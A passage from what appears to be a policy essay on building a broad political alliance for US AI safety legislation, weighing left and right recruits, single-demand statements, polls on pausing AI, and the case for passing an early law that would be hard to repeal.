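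YouGov's trend suggests that liberals are now the easiest new members to find. But an alliance that grew only on the left would depend on the priorities of Democratic leaders, just as dr_s feared that right-wing allies would depend on Trump's. Conservatives with institutions of their own, such as churches, would be harder to recruit but more useful. Travis M. found that spirituality predicted concern about AI, though the effect was very small, and that political views did not predict it.

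The campaign against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is the best evidence that varied membership helps, though its members only had to block a bill. Each new group also brings its own requests and embarrassments. At the Pro-Human Assembly, according to Shepard and Birnbaum, parents described what chatbots had told their children before the children killed themselves, and Ashley Judd talked about bias against women. A conservative member might want to act on the parents' accounts but see bias against women as someone else's cause.

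Limiting joint statements to one demand avoids that difficulty. People with different reasons could sign the Statement on Superintelligence because it asked for only one thing, and the Anti-Saloon League got its amendment by judging politicians on a single issue. But support depends on the demand. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When it asked what companies should do about the pace of development, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

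Politico's question about a pause got more support, perhaps because the pollsters described today's AI as "good enough". According to The Express Tribune, 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58 percent to 28, but Trump voters by only 44 to 40. An alliance that demanded only a general pause would therefore split Trump voters almost evenly. A ban on superintelligence alone might do better, because it would let people keep the AI they use, but neither poll tested it.

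People can also sign a single demand without much thought. Two of the left-wing signers in the cloning debate turned out not to have understood the statement they had signed, and a shorter text without reasons would not have helped them. The alliance would need to ask its members in private what they thought they were supporting, and some might leave as a result.

### Passing a law while support lasts

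A law can outlast the alliance that passed it. The First Step Act of 2018 stayed in force after many Republicans went back to attacking criminal justice reform, because repealing it would have required a new majority. Opponents normally need 60 Senate votes to repeal a law, so once a bill has passed, the alliance has to keep only 41 senators instead of 60. In the example with two independent blocs, this raises the alliance's chance of success from 64 to 96 percent. After an early law passes, the allies only have to block its repeal, and since 2025 they have been better at blocking legislation than at passing it.

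The protection is incomplete. A president can enforce a law weakly or exempt companies from it, and a budget bill that needs only a simple majority can take away an agency's funding. Prohibition was written into the Constitution and still ended in 1933, once enough people thought it was doing harm.

Acting early also means accepting whatever Congress will pass now. Given the polls, that is more likely to be safety standards than a halt, and alliances may have to accept preemption of state laws in return. If MIRI is right, standards for today's companies would not prevent the disaster, and legislators who had voted for them could say that they had dealt with AI. However, after an accident, it would be easier to strengthen a regulator that already had inspectors and a budget than to create one from nothing.

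In the autumn of 2026, an early law was unlikely however much people worried. Shepard and Birnbaum thought any proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year, because Congress expected to spend its short post-election session on the Pentagon's budget. In June, only 6 percent of voters had put AI among their top two issues, so few members of Congress had much to fear from waiting.

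Allies who disagree about the details could pass a temporary law and promise to revise it, as Congress did with human trafficking. That would make the first vote easier. But when the law expired, the alliance would again need 60 senators to renew it, rather than the 41 needed to block a repeal, and some of its members might have lost interest by then.
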